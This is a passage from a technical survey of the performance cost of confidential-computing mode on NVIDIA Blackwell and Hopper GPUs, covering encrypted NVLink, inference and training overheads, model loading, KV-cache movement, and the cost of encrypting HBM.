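Blackwell has encryption hardware in the link itself, which runs at or near the link's full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Several customers can therefore share one set of switches. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two, and eight of one. Fabric Manager, the host program that configures the switches, takes 10 to 20 seconds to activate a partition. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines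 at the same time with two GPUs each, and each machine detected only its own GPUs. Partition sizes are fixed, so a model that needs three GPUs still takes up four.

With confidential mode on, Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between the two GPUs of one partition, about 45 times the speed between host and GPU on the same kind of server. They did not repeat the test with confidential mode off, so the result shows that the encrypted link is fast but not how much encryption slows it.

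Sharing the switches also leaves a gap in attestation. On Hopper, attestation measures the switches as well as the GPUs. On the B300, a customer has to trust Fabric Manager and its routes, and can see only which GPUs are linked and whether the links are healthy. Encryption should limit the harm, because a misrouted message would still be ciphertext. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate, attested virtual machine and having it sign the routes. This work happens before the customer's machine starts, so it should not slow text generation.

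### Bandwidth and delay

Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted link on four B200s. Simple copies lost 11% to 12% of their bandwidth when the GPU's dedicated copy hardware moved the data, and 18% when its ordinary cores did. They also tested very small writes and collective operations, in which all the GPUs take part.

| Exchange between B200s | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
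| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| One small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper gives the loss for both collective operations as 10%, but its bandwidth figures yield 16% and 13%. These corrected losses are about the same as for plain copies, so they don't support Asad and Grunseid's claim that collectives hide part of the slowdown by overlapping their transfers.

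Verma and Drean obtained similar results on B300s, with 11% less bandwidth for large transfers and an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange of up to 1 MB. They repeated the tests on H200s, which are Hopper GPUs whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Bandwidth still fell by 6% and each exchange still took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds, so encryption cannot be the main cause of the delay. They attribute the delay to set-up work that the GPU's secure firmware does for every operation between GPUs, though the firmware is closed and they inferred this by elimination. A customer willing to send NVLink traffic unencrypted would therefore regain perhaps five percentage points of bandwidth, but the delay would shrink very little.

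### Switches that can no longer add

Encrypting the link also prevents the NVLink switches from doing the addition in an all-reduce. On an ordinary server, each GPU sends its numbers once, and the switch adds them and returns the total to every GPU, using a function called multicast. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switches as untrusted, so they receive only ciphertext, which they cannot add. The GPUs have to pass the data among themselves and add it on their own cores. Hopper's switches are inside the trusted area and can still do the addition. Verma and Drean give this as one reason Hopper loses less performance than Blackwell with several GPUs. They expect this difference to last, but think NVIDIA could fix the slow kernel launches.

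Losing multicast can also slow operations that hardly need it. FlashInfer has a kernel that merges an all-reduce with the calculation that follows. The kernel requests multicast memory, and when the request fails, the server falls back on slower, separate operations. NVIDIA's patch to SGLang gives the kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

Nobody has published a controlled test of how much losing multicast slows a workload. *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, cites a GitHub ticket and attributes a 61% slowdown of Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang to the loss of multicast. It also claims that software cannot fix the problem, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's own test of the same model on B300s with patched software, where throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. But NVIDIA ran its baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory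 option, which speeds up collective operations and can use multicast, so its figures may leave out part of the loss.

### Short answers and long answers

Asad and Grunseid ran the most detailed serving tests, using MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of which are active for each token. They split the model over eight B200s with tensor parallelism and used a patched version of SGLang, so the blocked copies described in the previous section added little overhead. With 32 requests in progress and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the overhead depended mainly on the length of the answer. The last column, calculated from their throughput figures, gives the extra time the server needed to complete 32 requests.

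| Answer length in tokens | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead | Time added per 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |
| 2,048, first set of five runs | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.95 s |
| 2,048, second set of five runs | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.73 s |

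For 2,048-token answers, 3% is a better estimate of the overhead than 1%, because the 1% figure comes from a single run and the other two figures are medians of repeated runs. Using 3%, confidential mode added a nearly constant 0.7 to 1.0 seconds per 32 requests, whether the answers had 256 tokens or 2,048. The overhead must therefore arise once per request, most likely during prefill.

In prefill, each all-reduce carries data for every token of the prompt, and the GPUs wait while it crosses the link, but in decode it carries data for only one new token per request. Asad and Grunseid add that decode spends most of its time reading the model's weights from HBM, so a slightly slower exchange has little effect on total time. Longer answers have more decode steps for each prefill, so the time encryption adds to prefill becomes a smaller share of the total.

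Asad and Grunseid attribute this cost to encrypted traffic, but lower bandwidth can't account for all of it. At 156 GB/s instead of 185, an all-reduce takes 19% longer. The run with 256-token answers took 17% longer in total. For lower bandwidth alone to explain that, the GPUs would have had to spend about 90% of their time exchanging data, leaving almost none for processing the prompts and generating the answers. The delay per exchange, slower kernel launches and the missing multicast probably explain the rest. Asad and Grunseid also cite the GPUs' higher utilisation in confidential mode as a sign that the GPUs were busy encrypting. But utilisation usually means the share of time in which any kernel is running, even one that is waiting for another GPU's data.

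The number of simultaneous requests mattered less. With 2,048-token answers, there was no measurable overhead at 1 or 8 requests, and the overhead levelled off at 5.4% from 64 requests upwards. Verma and Drean found much larger losses with Kimi K2.6, another large mixture-of-experts model, on eight B300s and an unpatched copy of vLLM. Throughput fell by 54% with one request and by 32% with 128.

Verma and Drean attribute much of their loss to the fixed delay per exchange and consider it hard to remove in software, but the MiniMax result casts doubt on that. With one request and confidential mode off, the server produced a token every 5.8 milliseconds. An extra 10 microseconds on each of the 120 all-reduces in a 60-layer model would have added 1.2 milliseconds per token and cut throughput by about 17%, yet Asad and Grunseid measured no slowdown. The delay may arise when the host dispatches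 each exchange separately. If so, a server that records its decode steps as CUDA graphs would largely avoid it, though no one has tested this directly.

### Four accelerators or eight?

When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight, the overhead for 2,048-token answers fell from about 3% to 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each all-reduce and less data crossed the encrypted link. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6, where the overhead with one request was 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. They attribute the difference to the number of exchanges, but part of it must arise because a step without encryption is shorter on eight GPUs, so any fixed delay adds a larger percentage to it.

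Both groups recommend splitting a model across no more GPUs than necessary, which reduces the overhead. The MiniMax figures suggest that operators should do this even with confidential mode off, provided that the model fits on four GPUs. With confidential mode on, a four-GPU server handling 32 requests produced 2,420 tokens per second, so two such servers would produce 4,840. Eight GPUs working together on 64 requests produced 3,943. The two separate servers would therefore produce 23% more with confidential mode on, and 18% more with it off.

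Asad and Grunseid also advise operators with long prompts to avoid tensor parallelism in the attention layers. They compared two models, with 32 concurrent requests and 256-token answers.

| Prompt length in tokens | Overhead with tensor parallelism in attention (MiniMax-M2.7, 4 GPUs) | Overhead without it (Qwen3.5-397B, 8 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
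| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, every additional prompt token adds traffic to the encrypted link, and the answer is too short to amortize the overhead. Without tensor parallelism, the attention layers don't need to sum results across GPUs. The remaining overhead is a mostly fixed delay per step, which matters less as longer prompts add computation to each step.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Asad and Grunseid write that the two series differ only in how the model is split, but the models and the numbers of GPUs differ too. Their other results point the opposite way. With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, 16 requests, 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 had no measurable overhead. Those runs used CUDA graphs for prefill and overlapped scheduling, which were both off in the comparison above. Until someone runs the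 same model split both ways with the same settings, an operator with long prompts should test both before rebuilding a server to follow this advice.

### Training

GPUs exchange data throughout training, and there is no long decode phase to dilute the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for large-scale training. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two existing models with ready-made recipes from another NVIDIA library, NeMo AutoModel. They tested full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Every run used eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report that steps took 13%, 24% and 11% longer, and the table lists the equivalent losses in throughput.

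| Training run | GPU | Overhead | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | B200 | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | B200 | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | B200 | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 30% | Verma and Drean |
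| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 32% | Verma and Drean |

Asad and Grunseid attribute their entire training overhead to encrypted collective operations. The FP8 run does not fit this explanation. Its steps became 24% longer, but an all-reduce takes only 19% longer, so even a GPU that did nothing but exchange data would have slowed by less than the FP8 run did. They argue that FP8 shortens the arithmetic, so the same traffic takes up a larger share of each step. But with confidential mode off, the FP8 step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. Confidential mode then added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 to the 16-bit one. Extra small operations are a more likely cause, because the FP8 method they used tracks the largest values in each array of numbers, and GPUs that share a layer normally have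 to exchange these records.

Verma and Drean's runs on H200s are further evidence that encryption is not the main cause of the slowdown. Those GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic, yet they lost about as much performance as the B300s, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Verma and Drean attribute the loss to the work surrounding each step, such as kernel launches, transfers from the host and coordination between GPUs. This would also explain why LoRA slows down more, since it needs less arithmetic per step but almost as much of that surrounding work.

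The two groups' recipes are too different to show exactly why one lost about twice as much performance as the other. Megatron probably gives the GPUs larger pieces of work at a time, which would mean fewer launches and exchanges. A reasonable planning estimate is a 10% to 12% loss for a carefully tuned training run and 20% to 30% for fine-tuning with standard recipes.

### From one server to a rack

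NVIDIA says its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area beyond eight GPUs, joining 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in one security domain across NVLink. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack. No one appears to have published a measurement of the system's encryption overhead. University researchers do not seem to have tested Blackwell's encrypted links either, so the figures for real hardware come from companies with a stake in confidential computing.

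The B200 results suggest that overhead will depend more on how operators use the rack than on its size. Asad and Grunseid expect no additional overhead in a larger system if the same number of GPUs takes part in each all-reduce. An operator who divides the rack into separate groups of four or eight GPUs should see overheads like those on a single server, if Rubin's links behave like Blackwell's. Spreading one model's experts over all 72 GPUs is riskier because it relies on many small messages, and confidential mode slowed small writes most on the B200, to about four times their normal duration.

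## What does it cost to load models and move caches?

Once a server has loaded its model and has room in HBM for every request's KV cache, only tokens and short lists of numbers cross the PCIe link. The bulk of the data stays in HBM, which confidential mode does not encrypt. In a simple memory test on a B300, Yin and Wang measured 2,879 GB/s with the mode on. That is 9% less than with it off, but about 250 times the 11.3 GB/s at which the host could send data to the GPU. The link's low bandwidth hurts performance only when gigabytes have to cross it, which happens when a server loads a model, switches to another one, moves KV caches to host memory and back, or sends them to a different server.

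### Loading one model

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B takes up 59 GiB, or 63.4 GB, in 15 files. If a loader used the full bandwidth of the link, the transfer would take

63.4 GB ÷ 55 GB/s ≈ 1.2 s with confidential mode off, or

63.4 GB ÷ 11 GB/s ≈ 5.8 s with it on.

With the mode on, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, about 50 times as long as the link needed. Yin and Wang blame the software, which parses the files one after another, stages the data in host memory and sends everything through a single CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU). The much slower RTX Pro 6000 took the same 287 seconds, so the accelerator was not the bottleneck. The fixed overhead of each copy probably isn't the cause either, because even at the 330 microseconds they infer for a small copy, more than 800,000 copies would be needed to account for the extra time.

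Their solution relies on the fact that, in confidential mode, opening more contexts increases bandwidth but opening more streams within one context doesn't. On the RTX Pro 6000, bandwidth rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. On the B300, several processes together reached 34 GB/s, or 62% of the normal speed. Encryption is probably limited to about one processor core at a time per context, not per GPU as Asad and Grunseid had concluded. They saw bandwidth fall from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s when they went from one host thread to sixteen, but all their threads shared one context.

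Yin and Wang then sped up the loader in stages, with confidential mode on throughout.

| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s |
| With a lasting pool of eight contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s |
| With the pool opened in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

Eight threads let the loader work on several parts of the model at once. The fastsafetensors program copies weights to the accelerator in groups, and the pool of contexts sends several groups in parallel. The GPU then unpacks and assembles them in its own memory.

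Contexts are slow to set up in confidential mode. Opening eight of them took 5.2 seconds, closing them took 3.9, and reserving memory took another 0.3. An early version that opened new contexts for each file took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. Keeping the same eight contexts for the whole load cut this to 20 seconds. The last version opens them before loading begins and closes them in the background afterwards. This hides the set-up time, but a server with nothing else to do while the contexts open still has to wait.

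Yin and Wang's "34x model-load slowdown", the difference between 287 and 8.4 seconds, compares two loaders that both ran with confidential mode on, so it doesn't measure the cost of the mode. They do not report how long either loader would take with it off. About 90% of the time saved came from the eight threads and fastsafetensors, which would probably speed up an ordinary server as well. The faster loader also seems to have room for improvement. It loaded 63.4 GB in 8.4 seconds, or 7.6 GB/s, which is less than a single context achieved in the bandwidth test, so reading and unpacking the files must still take much of the time.

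For a server that loads one model and runs it for a week, even 287 seconds of loading is 0.05% of the time. Slow loading is a problem for operators who start extra servers when demand rises or need to replace a failed one quickly.

### Switching between models

Loading matters most when several models take turns on one accelerator. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU held one model at a time, and a scheduler batched requests for each model before switching. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and the answers were only 50 tokens long. The tests covered irregular, bursty and gradually rising traffic, with deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds per request.

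With confidential mode off, throughput was 45% to 70% higher and requests took 20% to 30% less time. Turning it on therefore cut throughput by 31% to 41% (0.45/1.45 and 0.70/1.70) and lengthened requests by 25% to 43%.

The confidential server met a 40-second deadline for 50% of requests, compared with 70% for the ordinary server. When the deadline was 80 seconds, both servers met it for more than 90% of requests. A company that processes invoices overnight might not notice the slowdown. Waits this long would be unacceptable for a chat service on either server.

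Martínez Ibarra and colleagues trace the loss to loading, because each batch ran equally fast in both modes once its model was on the GPU. Even the ordinary server spent less than half its time on inference, mostly because it was loading models, so the test is a severe one. It is also somewhat artificial, since the three models total 60 GB and the H100 has 80 GB of memory. An operator could keep all three loaded, with about 20 GB left for caches, and avoid switching. The results are more relevant to larger models that can't share a GPU, although a faster loader would probably reduce the loss there too.

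### Moving KV caches to host memory

When HBM fills up, a server can move the KV cache of an idle conversation to host memory and copy it back when the user replies. This normally saves time because the server doesn't have to repeat the prefill. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and say each request restored 1.1 GiB. Confidential mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

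Lower bandwidth explains only a small part of this. Copying 1.1 GiB takes 21 milliseconds at normal speed and 105 in confidential mode, which accounts for 84 of the 530 milliseconds added. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to queuing, because the cache copies and the scheduler's small copies compete for the same secure channels. When they set vLLM to run one step at a time, which also helped with ordinary decode, the wait fell to 413 milliseconds, 2% above the ordinary server's.

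That recovery is surprisingly large, since a change of schedule shouldn't remove the 84 milliseconds of extra copying. One possible explanation is that the server restored much less than 1.1 GiB. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang found that vLLM was copying gigabytes out to host memory and only megabytes back. If the B300 behaved the same way, most of the delay came from saving caches that the server never reused.

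Being more selective about which cache blocks to save also helps. On the RTX Pro 6000, setting vLLM to save only blocks that had appeared at least twice cut the outgoing data from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and the time to first token in confidential mode from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep weights and KV caches on the GPU and avoid moving them while serving requests. This is easier on newer hardware such as the B300, which has 267 GiB of usable memory.

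### Encrypting data before the accelerator asks for it

When a model is larger than HBM, the server has to keep some of the layers in host memory and copy them over for every step. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of doing this on an H100 in confidential mode, which cut the speed of large copies from 55.3 to 5.8 GB/s. The overhead reached 88% with OPT-66B, an older Meta model that needs 132 GB. They ran it with FlexGen, a program designed for models that don't fit on the GPU.

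Much of the time goes into waiting for the host to encrypt each block. PipeLLM has the host encrypt the next block while the GPU is still computing with the last one. The difficulty is that the host encrypts every transfer with a counter that rises by one each time. The GPU keeps its own count and can decrypt a transfer only if the two agree. This prevents an attacker from recording a transfer and sending it again, but it means that PipeLLM has to predict both which block the GPU will need and how many other transfers will come first. It works as follows:

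1. PipeLLM picks out the transfers worth predicting by size, since blocks of weights and KV cache are usually larger than 128 KB and other transfers smaller than 8 KB. It then predicts the next block from the pattern so far. FlexGen loads layers in the same order each time, while vLLM brings back paused requests in reverse order.
2. Spare processor threads encrypt the predicted block. They use a counter value slightly ahead of the current one, which leaves room for small transfers in between. The ciphertext stays in the virtual machine's private memory for now.
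3. When the program requests a copy, PipeLLM checks that the address and length match its prediction. It also write-protects the original data, so that it can detect any change made after encryption.
4. If the block's counter value is still ahead, PipeLLM first sends other blocks from the same batch, or one-byte dummy transfers, until the count catches up. If the count has already passed that value, PipeLLM discards the ciphertext and encrypts the block again.

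When a server moves data out of the GPU, PipeLLM decrypts it in the background, since the server rarely reads a KV cache or layer right after moving it out. PipeLLM requires no changes to the serving program.

| Workload on one H100 | Overhead without PipeLLM | Overhead with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Models larger than HBM (FlexGen) | 83–88% | under 20% |
| OPT-30B with KV caches moved out and back (vLLM) | 33–53% | 5–14% |
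| LoRA fine-tuning of OPT-30B | 36% | under 20% |

The vLLM row is less certain than the others because Tan and colleagues call the 53% a drop in throughput in one place and an increase in latency in another. The experiment measured latency at different request rates.

When Tan and colleagues made every prediction of the order fail, performance fell by only 8.3%, mainly because of the dummy transfers. The remaining overhead arises largely because copies still reached only about 40 GB/s even when encryption no longer delayed them. The dummy transfers also reduce secrecy slightly, because an observer who spots them can tell that the server is moving data in and out of HBM and can estimate how often the predictions fail. Nobody yet knows whether an attacker could use this information.

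Although the weights never change, Tan and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of resending the same encrypted copy, because the counter exists to prevent such reuse. They suggest that future accelerators could support reuse safely with dedicated hardware.

PipeLLM may help less on Blackwell, where Yin and Wang found that the limit was the number of secure channels, not the speed of encryption. Blocks that the host encrypted early would still have to queue for a channel. No one appears to have tested PipeLLM on a Blackwell GPU.

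### Sending caches to another server

Many large services run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators, because prefill needs computing power and decode needs memory bandwidth. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lists Mooncake, DeepSeek's system and NVIDIA's Dynamo as examples. The prefill server has to send each request's KV cache over the network to the decode server.

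On ordinary servers, the fastest method is GPUDirect RDMA, in which the network card reads and writes the GPU's memory directly. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that without it, the sending host first copies the cache into its own memory, and the receiving host copies it from there to its GPU.

Confidential mode prevents a GPU from sending a cache directly to a GPU on another host. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with the mode. The network card is outside the protected area, so letting it read HBM would expose the data the mode is supposed to hide. Asad and Grunseid describe how the cache must instead go from the first GPU to its host, then to the other host, then to the second GPU. It crosses the slow encrypted link between GPU and host twice, and the hosts also have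 to encrypt it for the network between them. The hosts can't use the pinned memory that fast network transfers normally rely on.

At the link speeds that Yin and Wang measured on a B300, a 10 GB cache would take 0.8 seconds to leave one GPU and 0.9 seconds to enter the other, not counting network time. The software determines how much of this delay the user notices. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Mooncake sends the cache layer by layer while prefill is still running, so the transfer may add no delay. A common vLLM connector waits until prefill has finished, so the entire transfer adds to the time to first token. Long sessions with AI agents are the worst case, because Mooncake and DeepSeek's system resend the full cache at every turn.

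As of October 2026, no published measurement of separate prefill and decode in confidential mode seems to exist. Asad and Grunseid say they did not test it, and Yin and Wang leave networking between servers to future work. Their closest result shows how slow a badly configured system can be. When they disabled NVLink between GPUs, NVIDIA's communication library fell back on an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 MB/s. At that speed, moving a 1.1 GiB cache would take about two minutes.

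NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* gives a rough idea of the possible slowdown, using ordinary servers on Amazon's cloud. With direct access to GPU memory, separating the phases added only 37 milliseconds to the time to first token for Llama-3.1-8B with 8,000-token prompts, and raised throughput from 204 to 248 tokens per second. Without direct access, caches moved at about 1 GB/s, and the service was about three times slower than one that kept both phases together. A confidential server might do better, since its link to the GPU can carry 11 to 12 GB/s. That is slightly more than the 9.6 GB/s the network carried in the test with direct access, so the detour need not be the bottleneck if the software could overlap its stages, though it would be on a faster network.

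If the detour proves too slow, an operator will have to run both phases on the same accelerators. In NVIDIA's test, that would reduce throughput by 18% (44/248), a loss that none of the single-server comparisons include. The loss depends on prompt length, since separating the phases did not increase throughput at 1,000 tokens.

A service that fits on one server could instead run the two phases on different GPUs and send caches over NVLink, which is far faster than the link to the host. But NVIDIA notes that such transfers require one process to control both GPUs, whereas Dynamo normally runs the phases in separate containers. Larger services will need a network card that the GPU can trust, which TDISP would allow if both devices supported it.

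## What would encrypting the accelerator's own memory cost?

Confidential mode appears to leave data in HBM unencrypted. Decode reads the model's weights from HBM at every step, so any protection that slowed HBM would slow text generation far more directly than a slow PCIe link does. VentureBeat puts the HBM bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB300, which uses the same GPU as the B300, at about 8 TB/s. That is about 700 times as fast as a confidential host can send data to the GPU.

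### What current accelerators do

In a post introducing the H100's confidential mode, NVIDIA says it does not encrypt the GPU's HBM, which it calls "secure against everyday physical attack tools." In the same post, NVIDIA lists memory bandwidth among the things the mode does not slow down.

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, state that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does, and they expect this to add noticeable overhead. They could not test it because no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stay encrypted "in GPU memory", but their list of the boundaries that confidential mode encrypts omits HBM. Verma and Drean, Yin and Wang, and *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how a model is laid out in GPU memory, all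 describe HBM on Blackwell as unencrypted. These accounts are not fully independent. Yin and Wang, for instance, cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only the H100.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that Blackwell's HBM is unencrypted. Release notes from August 2025 say that the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its "external video memory", but they don't say this about the B200. When NVIDIA explains what slows down a B300 in confidential mode, it cites submitting work and the link to the host, and doesn't mention HBM. The difference between the cards makes sense because the RTX Pro 6000 uses GDDR7, which sits on the circuit board outside the GPU's package. This difference may also explain the confusion, since "Blackwell encrypts its memory" is true of the RTX Pro 6000 but apparently not of the other cards.

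The 9% drop that Yin and Wang measured in a B300's memory bandwidth with confidential mode on seems to point the other way, but slower kernel launches could explain all of it. Even with the mode off, their test reached only 3,156 GB/s, about 40% of what the memory can deliver. If each pass moved 1 GiB, it took 340 microseconds with the mode off and 373 with it on, a difference of 33 microseconds. When Verma and Drean launched a single kernel on a B300 and waited for the result, confidential mode added 41 microseconds.

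NVIDIA says that its next-generation Vera Rubin system protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either encryption or access control.

### Who can reach HBM

Access control keeps out attackers who rely on software. In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read over PCIe and other GPUs cannot read over NVLink. The GPU's own engines cannot copy data out of the region unless they encrypt it first. Data inside the region stays in plain text, so the GPU can work at full speed.

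Someone with physical access could try to bypass the checks by tapping the wires. Verma and Drean say confidential computing assumes that an attacker can read anything outside the chip. Taken strictly, this includes HBM, which is made of separate chips next to the GPU, but NVIDIA draws the boundary around the package that contains them all. The host's memory modules plug into slots, so an attacker can insert a device between a module and the motherboard. HBM has no slot, and Gu and colleagues warn that opening the package to reach its wires would probably destroy the chip.

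This is a good defence against a dishonest administrator, another customer or a technician with a bus analyser. It is weaker against a laboratory that can afford to ruin several GPUs while learning to open one safely. The laboratory would also have to read the memory while the GPU was running, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. NVIDIA does not promise protection against such attacks, so a customer who fears them would have to look for encrypted HBM.

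### Encryption, authentication codes and counters

Full protection of memory combines three techniques. The PCIe link already uses all of them, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how they work there.

1. Encryption hides the data. A hardware engine encrypts each block as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on return. The ciphertext is as long as the original, so there is nothing extra to store or move.
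2. An authentication code exposes tampering. The sender calculates a short code from the data and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If an attacker has altered the data, the codes do not match.
3. A counter exposes replay, as it does for the transfers that PipeLLM has to predict. Old data still match their old code, so the calculation must also include the count.

Counters also hide repetition. Without them, encrypting the same data twice with the same key gives the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't read the data can still tell that it repeated.

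A link needs only one counter for all the traffic in each direction. Memory is harder to protect. A memory chip returns whatever it holds and can't keep count, so the processor has to track how many times it has written each block. With billions of blocks, the counters don't fit on the processor and have to be stored in the same memory that the attacker can tamper with. The attacker could then replace a block, its authentication code and its counter with older versions that match one another.

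The usual solution is a tree. The processor calculates codes for groups of counters, then codes for groups of those codes, and so on until one value at the top covers everything. It keeps that value on the chip, where the attacker can't reach it. To check a block, the processor follows the tree upwards until it reaches a value it already trusts.

A count must also never repeat under the same key, so the key has to change before the counter runs out. NVIDIA's release notes warn that applications crash if the count runs out in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which cannot change keys while running. The customer then has to restart the virtual machine. In memory, changing the key would mean re-encrypting all the stored data.

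### What each technique adds to memory traffic

Suppose that an accelerator stores an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data. To read 64 bytes, it has to move 72, or 12.5% more. If memory bandwidth alone limits decode, each step takes 1.125 times as long, so the overhead is

1 − 1/1.125 ≈ 11%.

An 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes adds another 12.5% to the original traffic. A tree whose codes each cover eight entries of the level below adds 1/64 of the original traffic at its lowest level, 1/512 at the next, and so on. Together, the counters and tree add one-seventh, or 14.3%, if the accelerator reads memory in order and needs each part of the tree only once. Scattered reads would add more traffic.

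The table applies these figures to a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory. The last row is for a design tailored to neural networks, which the next part explains.

| Protection | Extra traffic | Overhead in decode | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | none | about 0% | none |
| Encryption and an 8-byte code per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 11% | 20 GB |
| The same with counters and a tree | 26.8% | 21% | 39 GB |
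| Encryption, an 8-byte code per 4 KB and counters kept on the chip | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4 GB |

These are upper estimates for a real server, because decode also spends time on arithmetic and on exchanges between GPUs. Prefill is mostly arithmetic and would slow down much less. The accelerator could also store its codes in spare bits that the memory reserves for error correction, so they would travel with the data without adding memory traffic.

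The lost memory could hurt performance as much as the lost bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode currently takes up a fixed 700 MB on a B200. Losing 39 GB would leave much less room for KV caches, so the server could handle fewer requests at once.

Encryption alone would need a lot of hardware but should add little delay. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, so matching the B300's memory bandwidth would take about 575 such cores. Dedicated circuits are far more efficient, and Blackwell already has them for NVLink, which VentureBeat lists at 1.8 TB/s per GPU. Encrypting HBM on the same GPU would require a little over four times that throughput. On Rubin, where VentureBeat lists HBM at 22 TB/s and NVLink at 3.6 TB/s, it would require about six times the NVLink throughput. The circuits would take up chip area and power that NVIDIA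 could otherwise use for computation.

Encryption also makes each read slightly slower, but a GPU runs thousands of threads and can work on others while one waits for data. *CloakLM* claims that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead on every memory access". That claim seems too strong for encryption alone, and the paper's discussion of confidential computing includes no measurement to support it.

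The RTX Pro 6000 is the best available test because it encrypts its memory. It lost 10% of its throughput in Yin and Wang's comparison with the B300, but that loss also includes the effect of slow exchanges with the host, which could account for all of it. Yin and Wang report that the B300 runs at 1.55 to 3.8 times the speed of the RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, depending on the workload. If that range applies here, a 10% overhead on the slower card is between 4.7 and 11.5 milliseconds per step. The B300's loss without any memory encryption, 8.7 milliseconds per step, falls within that range.

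This doesn't settle how much encryption would slow HBM. GDDR7 is much slower than HBM, and NVIDIA's notes mention encryption but not codes or counters. If the card also encrypts its memory with confidential mode off, a comparison between the two modes wouldn't show any of the overhead. A simple bandwidth test on this card would help, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Using the regularity of neural networks

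The 21% in the table comes from protecting memory the way a general-purpose computer does, where any program may change any 64 bytes at any time. A neural network's memory accesses are much more predictable, so an accelerator could use far fewer codes and counters.

Counters record writes, and a server that answers requests rarely rewrites its data. It writes the weights once, when it loads the model, so one number can serve as the counter for all of them. It writes each KV cache entry once and only reads it until it frees the space for another request, so one counter per block of cache is enough, as long as the counter increases whenever the server reuses the block. Intermediate results change constantly, but the model's layers determine the order, so the accelerator can work out the count from the step and the layer. Mixture-of-experts models fit this scheme too, because reading an expert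 does not change its counter, even though nobody can predict which experts the next token will need.

A B200 with an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of memory would need 23 GB for the counters. One counter for every 64 KB would take 22 MB, which might fit on the chip. If the counters were on the chip, an attacker could not replace them, so the tree that guards against this would be unnecessary.

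Each code can also cover more data. An 8-byte code for every 4 KB adds only 0.2% to traffic, but the accelerator must read all 4 KB to check any part of it. This works well for weights and caches, which the accelerator reads in long runs, but a program that reads scattered values would mostly fetch data it doesn't need.

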